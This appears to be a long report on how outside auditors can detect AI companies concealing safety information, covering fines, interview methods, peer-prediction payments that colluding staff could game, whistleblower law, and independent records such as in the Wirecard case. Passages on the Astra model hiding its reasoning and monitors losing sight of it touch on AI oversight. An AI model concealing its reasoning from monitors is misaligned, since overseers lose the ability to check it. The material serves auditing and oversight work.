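Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $20 billion, and an honest answer would delay a launch by two weeks and cost it $50 million. The developer thinks a lie has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, so its expected fine for one violation of SB 53 is $100,000. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would be $1 million, which the developer takes in about every 26 minutes. Lying would still cost less than honesty under New York's higher penalty of $3 million.

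The largest EU fine would be $600 million. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine is $60 million, just enough to make lying unprofitable. If the chance of discovery fell to 5 percent, or the Commission imposed half the maximum, lying would be profitable again. The American fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves. The European fines might, if regulators have a realistic chance of discovering the lie.

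Besides a fine, a proven lie could lead to lawsuits from investors, lost government contracts and stricter regulation. Personal consequences may also deter the signatory more than a fine deters the company. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to an American federal agency about a material fact can face up to five years in prison. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also bars officers and directors of companies with publicly traded shares in the United States from misleading the accountants who audit their financial statements, but AI safety auditors have no equivalent protection.

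Such a rule would make coordinated misreporting harder to organize. The planners would have to find a signatory willing to risk her career on a false statement, or keep her ignorant of the misreporting. Keeping her ignorant is harder if she has to list the people and records she consulted, because each of those people can then say what they told her.

### Who chooses the interviewees, and who attends

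Interviews can reveal what a carefully drafted statement leaves out, but only if the auditor reaches people who know it. Suppose 200 people worked on a model and 12 of them know about a failed test. If the company picks eight interviewees, it can easily avoid all 12. If the auditor picks eight at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the 12 is about 40 percent, and with 30 interviewees it rises to about 87 percent. Auditors can improve the odds by also choosing people whose names appear in test logs, meeting invitations or code changes, and by including some who have moved to other teams.

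Staff who volunteer for interviews are convenient but unrepresentative. They might be unusually loyal or unusually critical, and the auditor cannot easily tell which. Permission to approach other Anthropic employees was therefore valuable to METR.

A manager's presence in an interview can discourage an employee from contradicting the official account. A company lawyer creates a similar problem, because the lawyer represents the company, whose interests may differ from the employee's. But employees may need legal advice about trade secrets or their own liability. They could bring their own lawyer, or ask to pause the interview and consult one.

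In November 2002, the United Nations Security Council gave arms inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis without government observers. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported two months later that eleven people his team had asked to see in Baghdad would speak only at a government office or with an official present. A few later agreed to private interviews, which he called informative. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, although the refusals had looked suspicious. The interviewees may have feared their government whether or not they had anything to hide. An auditor whose interviewees insist on having a manager present should treat the interviews as weak evidence but not assume that the company is hiding something.

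### Questions that a script does not cover

Auditors should not expect to recognize liars by their manner. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a review of lie-detection research, found that people distinguished lies from truth about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Comparing two people's accounts of details they had not prepared to discuss is more promising.

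Vrij and colleagues tested this in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009). Some pairs of participants had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, while others only pretended they had. The researchers interviewed each person separately. The liars' answers to predictable questions matched about as well as the honest pairs' did, but they matched less well when the researchers asked where things were in the restaurant or told them to draw its layout. By comparing the answers to unexpected questions, the researchers could classify up to 80 percent of participants correctly.

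Two engineers might both say that a safety review meeting approved a release. The auditor could ask each one separately who objected first, which chart the group discussed longest and what had to change before the next meeting. The auditor should interview them back to back, so that the first cannot brief the second, and then compare both accounts with the calendar, the minutes and earlier versions of the slides.

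Honest people also forget details, so two accounts of a real meeting from eight months ago may differ. Lies were easier to detect in the lunch study, because the event was recent and only the liars had to invent it. Employees who attended a real meeting and agreed to lie about one result can describe everything else from memory. The auditor therefore needs to ask about the disputed result itself, including who ran the test, how each employee learned the score and what they did next. A mismatch is a reason to check the records, but it doesn't prove that the employees agreed to lie.

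### Interviews that protect trade secrets

Baker and colleagues worked out interview procedures for agreements between rival states, a much more hostile setting than a company audit. They discuss most of these procedures as part of whistleblower programmes, but would also use the same meetings to question employees who have not come forward.

Inspectors first need to confirm that they are meeting the right people. A company could send impostors, or leave out everyone who worked on a hidden project. Baker and colleagues suggest checking each person's publications and social media, asking questions that someone in that job should be able to answer, and comparing the number of employees the company lists with what is normal for the work. Members of an incomplete or false group could also reveal the deception. Papers on three well-known AI systems list between 287 and 1,254 contributors, so inspectors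 often have a public list of names to start from.

An inspector can then check a company's declarations by showing employees the parts about their own work and asking whether they are true, or by asking employees for information that should match the declarations. The first method is better at finding omissions, because an employee who reads a list of training runs may notice that one is missing. The second is better against a rehearsed story, because employees do not see the answer they are supposed to confirm.

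To protect trade secrets, the company and the inspectors agree in advance which questions are allowed. Baker and colleagues also describe a supervised computer on which an employee can read the declarations. Representatives of both sides stay in the room but cannot see the screen or keyboard, so the inspector never reads the secret material and the company does not see how the employee responds. The inspector takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of declarations, to check that the employee saw the same declarations the company made elsewhere.

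These limits protect companies, but staff who know the permitted questions can rehearse their answers. Baker and colleagues also want employees to be able to tell the company whether inspectors pressed them for secrets, but the next interviewee could learn from those conversations what to expect. The company and the inspectors could agree on topics rather than exact questions, and employees could take complaints to a neutral person.

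Baker and colleagues expect interviews to become less useful if AI systems take over work that hundreds of people now do. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, which governments could abuse.

### Paying people for answers that predict a colleague's

Interviewers usually rely on liars making mistakes, but economists have also designed payments that make honesty the better choice even when nobody can check the answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

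Suppose two employees, Maya and Tom, each saw part of a safety test. Before the test, there was an even chance that the model had a serious problem. Each of them judged the result independently and had an 80 percent chance of being right. If Maya saw a problem, the chance that Tom saw one too is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The auditor asks both of them separately what they saw. From Maya's answer, the auditor works out a prediction of Tom's. If she reports a problem, the prediction is a 68 percent chance that he will too. If she reports no problem, the prediction is a 68 percent chance that he will report none. The auditor then pays her by this rule, where p is the probability the prediction gave to Tom's actual answer:

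payment = $1,000 × [1 − (1 − p)²]

She receives $898 if their answers match and $538 if they differ. Tom's payment works the same way.

If Maya saw a problem and expects Tom to be honest, telling the truth earns her an average of 0.68 × $898 + 0.32 × $538 ≈ $783. If she lies, their answers will match only 32 percent of the time, and she will earn about $653 on average. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone, even if the auditor doesn't know what happened in the test.

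But suppose that Maya and Tom agree beforehand to report no problem, whatever they see. Their answers always match, so each earns $898. If Maya breaks the agreement and reports a problem, she earns only $538. The shared lie is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays $116 more than the honest one, so the auditor would be rewarding the coordinated misreporting that the payments were meant to prevent.

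Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser knew that their method had such unhelpful equilibria, and later researchers tried to make them less attractive. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) does this by asking people about many items. A simple version rewards Maya when her answer matches Tom's on the same test, but subtracts the same amount when her answer on one test matches his on a different test. If both always report no problem, they match in both comparisons and earn nothing. Honest answers match 68 percent of the time on the same test and 50 percent of the time on different tests, so honest employees earn 18 percent of the full reward on average.

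This defeats a simple agreement, but a more detailed script still works. Suppose a manager gives Maya and Tom a list that marks half the tests as flawed and half as clean, regardless of the real results. Their answers then match every time on shared tests and about half the time on different tests, so they earn about 50 percent of the reward, nearly three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. The manager could use the list to admit many trivial problems while hiding every serious one.

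Another approach compares each report with several others. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) shows how to design payments that resist some kinds of collusion, including collusion by a group that controls only some of the reports. These payments could help an auditor who has honest sources outside the group, such as a contractor or a former employee. They offer much less protection if the planners can coach everyone who saw the test.

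Experimental evidence also suggests that people find the dishonest equilibria on their own. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes a repeated online game in which participants paid under a peer prediction scheme learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. When payment did not depend on other people's answers, most participants told the truth.

An AI company's employees could coordinate far more easily than strangers online, and they would have more to lose, since a bonus of a few hundred dollars is trivial beside a salary, shares or the threat of dismissal. Peer prediction might still encourage employees who haven't agreed on a story to make the effort to remember and answer carefully. If employees have agreed on a lie, an auditor would do better to pay for statements that independent evidence later confirms. This removes the reward for matching a colleague's answer,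 but it works only for facts that leave evidence outside the group.

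## Whistleblowers and other insider sources

An insider source is a current or former worker who gives an auditor or an authority information that the company did not choose to provide. If a company never declared a training run, an auditor interviewing employees has no reason to ask about it, and even a truthful employee may not bring it up. An insider source can tell the auditor that the run exists and where to look for it.

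### What a tip can and cannot do

If one of a company's 400 internal projects ran a model without the required safeguards, an auditor with time to examine 20 projects at random has a 5 percent chance of picking that one. If an engineer names the project and the week it ran the model, the auditor can go straight to it.

A good tip can redirect an inquiry, as a defection did for arms inspectors in Iraq in 1995, but it is not proof. An engineer who offers one may have misunderstood a test, repeated gossip or invented the story to hurt a manager. The auditor still needs evidence that would persuade someone who distrusts the engineer, such as job records or bills for computing time. Asking for three months of records is safer than asking for one week, because a narrow request could reveal that someone has talked and help managers guess who.

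A tip can help an auditor even if the auditor is not allowed to publish it. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees, but an employee can still tell Apollo what to try to establish independently.

Inside information can also expose gaps in a company's official answers. When two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to a letter from Representative Greg Casar did not mention the warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Casar and 19 colleagues pointed out the omission in October, citing The New York Times, which had seen internal emails. Whether the reply was misleading depends on what Casar had asked, but he could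 not have known about the omission without the emails.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on insiders comes from finance. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. It drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits and excluded weak ones, such as those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. Most companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

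The researchers searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each fraud to light. The person newspapers called the whistleblower was often not the first to do so. For Enron, the researchers credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Industry-specific regulators and the media each accounted for 13 percent, auditors for 10.5 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator, for about 7 percent.

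Dyck and colleagues explain the employees' lead partly by access, since employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas an outsider has to search for it. Auditors also had a reason to keep quiet. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came out in some other way.

Employees who blew the whistle also suffered for it. In 37 percent of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. The true risk may be higher, since people who expected the harshest treatment probably never spoke up.

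The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. Employees may therefore miss most frauds, even if they are the best source on the known ones.

### Do rewards bring people forward?

Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. This mostly helps employees in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14 percent of the frauds in other industries.

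The gap remained when the researchers allowed for two other ways healthcare might differ. It is heavily regulated, and its companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. But the researchers' percentages imply only about nine employee cases in healthcare, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The rewards were unusually large and slow to arrive. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting roughly five to ten years.

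*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which financial rewards made participants more likely to report wrongdoing and did little to weaken their other motives. Fear of disapproval discouraged reporting when the public knew little about the harm, so it could also deter employees from reporting technical AI risks. Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* estimates that a few large whistleblower cases involving Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, saved several times as much in later spending as the government recovered in settlements.

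Legal protection without a reward has a weaker record. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, led more employees to come forward. They had only about two years of data from after the law passed, so they could have missed a slower effect.

None of these studies looked at AI safety. The False Claims Act pays rewards out of money the government recovers from people who defrauded it, and hiding a safety test creates no such money to recover.

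### How likely is a secret to leak?

If each person who knows a secret decides independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report is:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × t)

Here n is the number of people who know, r is the chance that each reports it in a given year, and t is the number of years. The rates in the table are invented.

| People who know | Chance that each reports, per year | Period | Chance of at least one report |
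|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 2 years | 70% |
| 5 | 2% | 2 years | 18% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 2 years | 26% |
| 30 | 2% | 2 months | 10% |

A company can therefore protect a secret about equally well by telling few people or by making those who know afraid to report it. The last row matters most to auditors. A secret that would probably come out within two years has only a 10 percent chance of coming out during a two-month audit. Auditors should therefore keep a reporting channel open after they publish and be ready to correct their conclusions.

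People who share a secret do not decide independently whether to report it. They have the same managers, hear the same rumours and notice what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that half of companies are so intimidating that nobody ever reports, however many people know, while at the other half each person has a 4 percent chance of reporting each year. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance that a secret known to 30 people leaks within two years falls from 70 percent to about 46 percent.

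Employees may also wait for each other. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models potential victims deciding whether to report an abuser. When a convicted abuser would face a severe punishment, each victim is more willing to report if others are likely to. Reports can then become almost worthless as evidence, partly because people base them on what they expect others to do. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) includes retaliation and finds a similar problem when a court adds up several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence.

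The extreme result in these models may not apply to employees who saw the same failed test, because they share the same knowledge, whereas the victims in the models suffer separate offences. But employees still have a reason not to go first. Once one person speaks, several others may follow, so an auditor who receives five reports in a week should find out whether each person saw the problem or heard about it from the first person to report it.

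### Why acting on every report can silence people

A whistleblower wants the auditor to act, but that action can reveal who the whistleblower is. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem with a model of three people, who in an audit would be the auditor, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows whether the manager is. The employee can send the auditor a message but has no documents to offer. The manager cannot read the message but can see whether the auditor intervenes.

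Suppose an auditor inspects a team if and only if its employee complains. The manager can then infer from an inspection that the employee complained, and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if one happens. The employee keeps quiet, so the auditor doesn't inspect and the manager never has to carry out the threat, which leaves the auditor unable to distinguish this team from an honest one.

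The auditor can protect employees by making an inspection weaker evidence that someone complained. Suppose there are 100 teams, each with one employee who could complain, and 10 of them do. The auditor inspects 60 percent of the teams with a complaint and 30 percent of the others, for a total of 6 + 27 = 33 inspections. A manager who sees the auditor arrive can then infer only an 18 percent chance (6 ÷ 33) that the employee complained. Complaining raises the chance of an inspection by 30 percentage points, compared with 100 if the auditor inspected every team with a complaint and no others. If managers punish the employee after every inspection, 27 of the 33 employees punished will not have complained, so keeping quiet protects employees much less.

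This protection makes inspections less efficient. Four of the ten complaints lead to no inspection, and 27 of the 33 inspections go to teams where nobody complained. The auditor also has to keep to the plan even when a complaint sounds alarming. That would be indefensible if the complaint concerned an immediate danger, so an auditor would need an exception for emergencies and another way to protect the people who report them.

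*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, gives a rule of thumb for starting such a system. The auditor should first get people to complain, then increase enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. In the example, the auditor could begin by inspecting 6 percent of teams with a complaint and 3 percent of the rest. A manager whose team was inspected would still infer an 18 percent chance that someone had complained. Once complaints arrived, the auditor could raise both rates tenfold without changing that inference.

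Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a related idea in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), a survey experiment with workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so nobody could tell whether a particular worker had really complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 percent and reports of sexual harassment by 271 percent, from rates below 2 percent under direct questioning.

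An AI auditor could copy this design. Say it asks all 200 people in a department whether they know of information that someone is keeping from the audit, and software records "yes" for a random 20 percent regardless of the answer. If 52 people, or 26 percent, appear as "yes", the estimated share who really said yes is:

(0.26 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 7.5%

That is about 15 people, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The auditor learns that there is probably something to find, but not what it is or who knows about it. Staff would have to trust whoever runs the software, so the company should not run it. The method protects people less once they give details, because a manager can often guess who wrote a complaint about a meeting that only three people attended.

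### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. All three worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI argued that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had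 helped METR with its investigation while at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

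- Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.
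- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked for the removal of that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said that the violations were repeated and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company had no problem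 with Wang's email access itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after a leak investigation, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, and that they had raised concerns inside the company. The public does not know what information OpenAI believes they mishandled, who received it, or which written rule they are accused of breaking. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish for legal or privacy reasons, or it may have none that would persuade a neutral reader.

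The disappearing messages are weak evidence of misconduct, because a careful employee discussing security problems with an authorized outsider might use them just as someone leaking secrets would. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had given staff a secure, approved way to talk to METR's team in private and the staff had avoided it. Korbak says he spoke to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal Slack, which the company controls, and on Signal.

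In a letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with all three requests. METR, which had already hired Greenblatt, was among the first four embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November, so the researchers' fear that the firings would end that relationship has not come true so far.

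On 29 October, Casar and his colleagues sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

Even if OpenAI admits more auditors, its staff may tell them less. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups. Wang and Korbak are both parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. If they are right, the effect could be large. In the leak calculation,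 when each person's chance of reporting fell from 2 to 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one report fell from 70 to 26 percent.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that an inquiry into Altman's conduct that year gave employees no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Without such a channel, investigators are likely to hear mainly from people who don't mind their managers knowing what they said.

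### When talking to the auditor breaks the rules

AI companies have good reasons to stop employees from sharing designs with outsiders, but an auditor needs employees to say things the company might prefer to keep private. If the confidentiality rules are vague, an employee can lose her job for answering an auditor's question honestly.

Clearer rules do not fully resolve the conflict. Anthropic, for example, excludes model architectures from what staff should share with METR. But the three researchers at OpenAI were worried about architectures, because new designs might hide a model's reasoning. Under a strict ban, staff could not explain the problem they wanted an auditor to examine. A narrower rule could let them describe how a design affects safety but not how to build it. An engineer could then tell the auditor that monitors can no longer read the model's reasoning on most long tasks,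 and the auditor could test that claim.

thezvi quotes the researchers' request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess. Useful rules would name the permitted topics, the people at the auditor who may receive information, and a secure channel that managers cannot read. They would also protect an employee who shares too much with the auditor in good faith. The company's risk would be limited because the auditor has a duty of confidentiality as well.

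A company could object that staff might use a channel it cannot monitor to pass secrets to an auditor who then leaks them. If there is specific evidence of a leak, the company could ask a neutral lawyer to examine the messages and report only whether an employee broke the rules. Managers would then not need to search the phones of people who talk to auditors.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in an open letter for better protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Later that year, senators questioned OpenAI about non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements that critics said discouraged staff from talking to regulators, as Whistleblower Network News reported. Protection has improved since then, but mostly for people who report to the government or inside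 their company.

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they can tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem | In force since 1 January 2026 |
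| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | The company's internal channel or a competent authority; the public in limited circumstances | The extension to the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US federal law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a responsible person inside the company | Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025; it does not appear to have become law |

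SB 53 protects an employee who reports a developer with reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An employee might, for example, report a company for failing to publish a safety framework or to tell the state about critical safety incidents (Fortune, 2025). Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

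The law has two gaps that matter for audits. First, it covers safety staff but not, for example, a data centre technician who notices an undeclared training run, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. Second, it does not list private auditors among the recipients of protected reports, so it might protect a safety researcher who reports a concern to her manager or the attorney general, but not if she reports it to METR.

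European law covers more people, and the Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. A private auditor is not a competent authority in Europe either, but the Directive lets a company have an outside organization run its internal reporting channel. If the company's auditor ran it, employees could report to the auditor with legal protection.

The American bill would cover contractors and protect reports of dangers to public safety, even if those dangers break no existing law. It does not include private auditors among the recipients of protected reports, and it offers no reward. Legislators in all three places could extend protection to good-faith disclosures made to an auditor to whom the company has given access. Until they do, an audit contract could promise the same protection, although an employee who is not a party to the contract might struggle to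 enforce it.

### Would bounties work for AI?

Some AI employees could already earn a reward under the SEC's whistleblower programme. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in cases where they exceed $1 million, and has paid more than $2 billion in total. An employee could qualify if her company's false account of its safety misled investors, but not if it misled only a safety auditor.

A bounty based on AI fines would be too small in California. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a 30 percent share would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Consider an employee with $3 million in shares that she would lose if the company fired her. She thinks a report carries a 50 percent chance of dismissal and a 20 percent chance of a reward. On money alone, she should report only if the reward exceeds:

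$3 million × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = $7.5 million

If the reward were 30 percent of the fine, the fine would have to be at least $25 million. Reducing her expected loss might be cheaper. If a rule let whistleblowers keep their company shares, so that her chance of losing them fell to 10 percent, a reward of $1.5 million would be enough. A fund that pays fixed sums for confirmed reports could also cover safety failures that lead to no fine.

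Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing how often shareholders' lawsuits proved frivolous. The rate was lower in healthcare, where rewards were available, than in other industries. The volume of tips can still be a burden. The SEC received almost 25,000 in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Auditors can reduce both problems by paying only for information that independent evidence confirms and by banning people who repeatedly submit nonsense. Auditors would still spend time checking reports, and falsely accused companies would spend time answering them.

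Self-interested people can also tell the truth. Dyck and colleagues describe a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy who tried to profit from what he knew by betting against its shares and offering the information to an investor, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. His motives were a good reason to check his claims carefully, but not to ignore them. Dynegy later paid $3 million to settle SEC charges over its accounting and trading. Other insiders want to avoid legal liability, which seems to have been a motive in 35 percent of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name. Promising leniency to the first participant who comes forward could therefore break up coordinated misreporting, since anyone who waits risks losing that leniency to someone else.

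Large rewards may tempt an insider to wait while the wrongdoing grows, since the fine grows with it. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay. In AI, waiting could leave a dangerous system in use, and a reward that starts at a set amount and shrinks over time would give people a better reason to report early.

The companies' most serious objection is that an employee hoping for a bounty might expose trade secrets by copying thousands of files, most of them irrelevant to safety and valuable to a rival. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That immunity does not cover disclosure to private auditors or journalists. An employee can often avoid the problem by telling the auditor which record to request instead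 of copying it, provided the auditor can get the record before anyone changes it.

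## Checking claims against records the company does not control

An employee can tell an auditor which record to request, but people who have agreed on a false account can alter the company's files as well as their answers. The auditor therefore needs to compare the company's record with one from someone outside the deception.

### What makes a record independent

Suppose a company declares two large training runs, and the auditor asks for its training log and its monthly report on chip use. Both list the same two runs. If the company's software produced both documents from one database, deleting a third run from that database would remove it from both. The match between them is therefore not independent evidence that the company declared every run.

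A bill from the firm that rents out the chips is better evidence than the company's own records. That firm wrote the bill to get paid, and anyone hiding a run on those chips would have to persuade someone there to falsify it. Physical traces, such as the electricity a data centre uses, are harder to falsify because nobody writes them. But someone has to measure them, so the auditor needs its own meter or one controlled by someone outside the company.

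An auditor can test the independence of any record with three questions:

- Who created it?
- Who could have changed it since?
- How did it reach the auditor?

A record is weak evidence of the audited company's honesty if the company controlled it at any point before it reached the auditor. For example, if the company scans a genuine bank statement and emails it to the auditor, an employee could have edited the scan.

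### How Wirecard's cash confirmations failed

The German payments company Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). In an escrow account, a trustee looks after money for other people. Wirecard had said that partner companies processed card payments for its customers and paid most of what they owed Wirecard into these accounts.

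The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard. After the Financial Times questioned whether the partner business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains that between 2016 and 2018, the trustee sent a letter each quarter confirming the balance, and Wirecard's accountants entered that figure in the books. The letters did not list individual payments.

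KPMG found no differences between Wirecard's books and the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY. But both figures came from the trustee, so the match was no evidence that the money existed. About €1 billion of payments had no other support. KPMG could trace only €85 million to bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary.

KPMG asked for statements from the bank that supposedly held the escrow money. By then the trustee had ended its contract with Wirecard and stopped answering. It had also recommended an Asian law firm as its successor. KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had checked the reliability or independence of either trustee before appointing it.

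The new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two other banks, and the evidence for this seemed to improve over several weeks. KPMG first received electronic copies of bank statements that named the trustee but not Wirecard. On 4 March 2020, an employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG in person that the money belonged to Wirecard. Later that month, EY sent KPMG scans of letters in which both banks appeared to confirm this.

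KPMG still did not treat the letters as reliable. It wanted replies directly from the office at each bank that normally handles such inquiries, but the pandemic delayed them. In April, KPMG reported that it could not say whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard (2020) responded that the revenues had met the standard of an ordinary annual audit, and that a forensic investigation required more data.

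In June, EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) to investigate documents claiming that it held more than €800 million for Wirecard. The bank told EY that the certificate was "bogus" and that Wirecard had never been a client, according to Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020). BPI's president said that a very junior officer appeared to have helped create the certificate. The chief executive of the other bank, BDO Unibank, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that a rogue employee had forged its officers' signatures. Silicon Canals reports that the governor of the Philippine central bank later said there was no evidence that the money had entered the country's financial system.

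EY called the scheme "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving people at several institutions, and argued that even a very thorough audit might miss such a fraud. This defence has some force, because even a confirmation from inside a bank can be false. Fortune (2020) reports that fraudsters commonly forge the whole document, or bribe or coerce an "inside man" to issue a false one on genuine letterhead. But BPI exposed the false certificate within days of EY's inquiry, so asking the right office made a large difference.

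ISA 505, the international standard on outside confirmations, requires auditors to choose whom to ask, send the requests themselves and receive the answers directly. Auditors should also find the recipient's address independently and write to a central office, since a local employee is easier to corrupt than a whole department.

Asking the company for more paperwork is a poor substitute for checking records it does not control. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested about a €50 million payment, according to The Irish Times (2022). He denied any part in the wider fraud.

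### How samples contradicted North Korea's declaration

In May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first list of nuclear material. The country declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. The plutonium was there as declared, but laboratory analysis showed that its composition did not fit North Korea's account of the fuel it came from.

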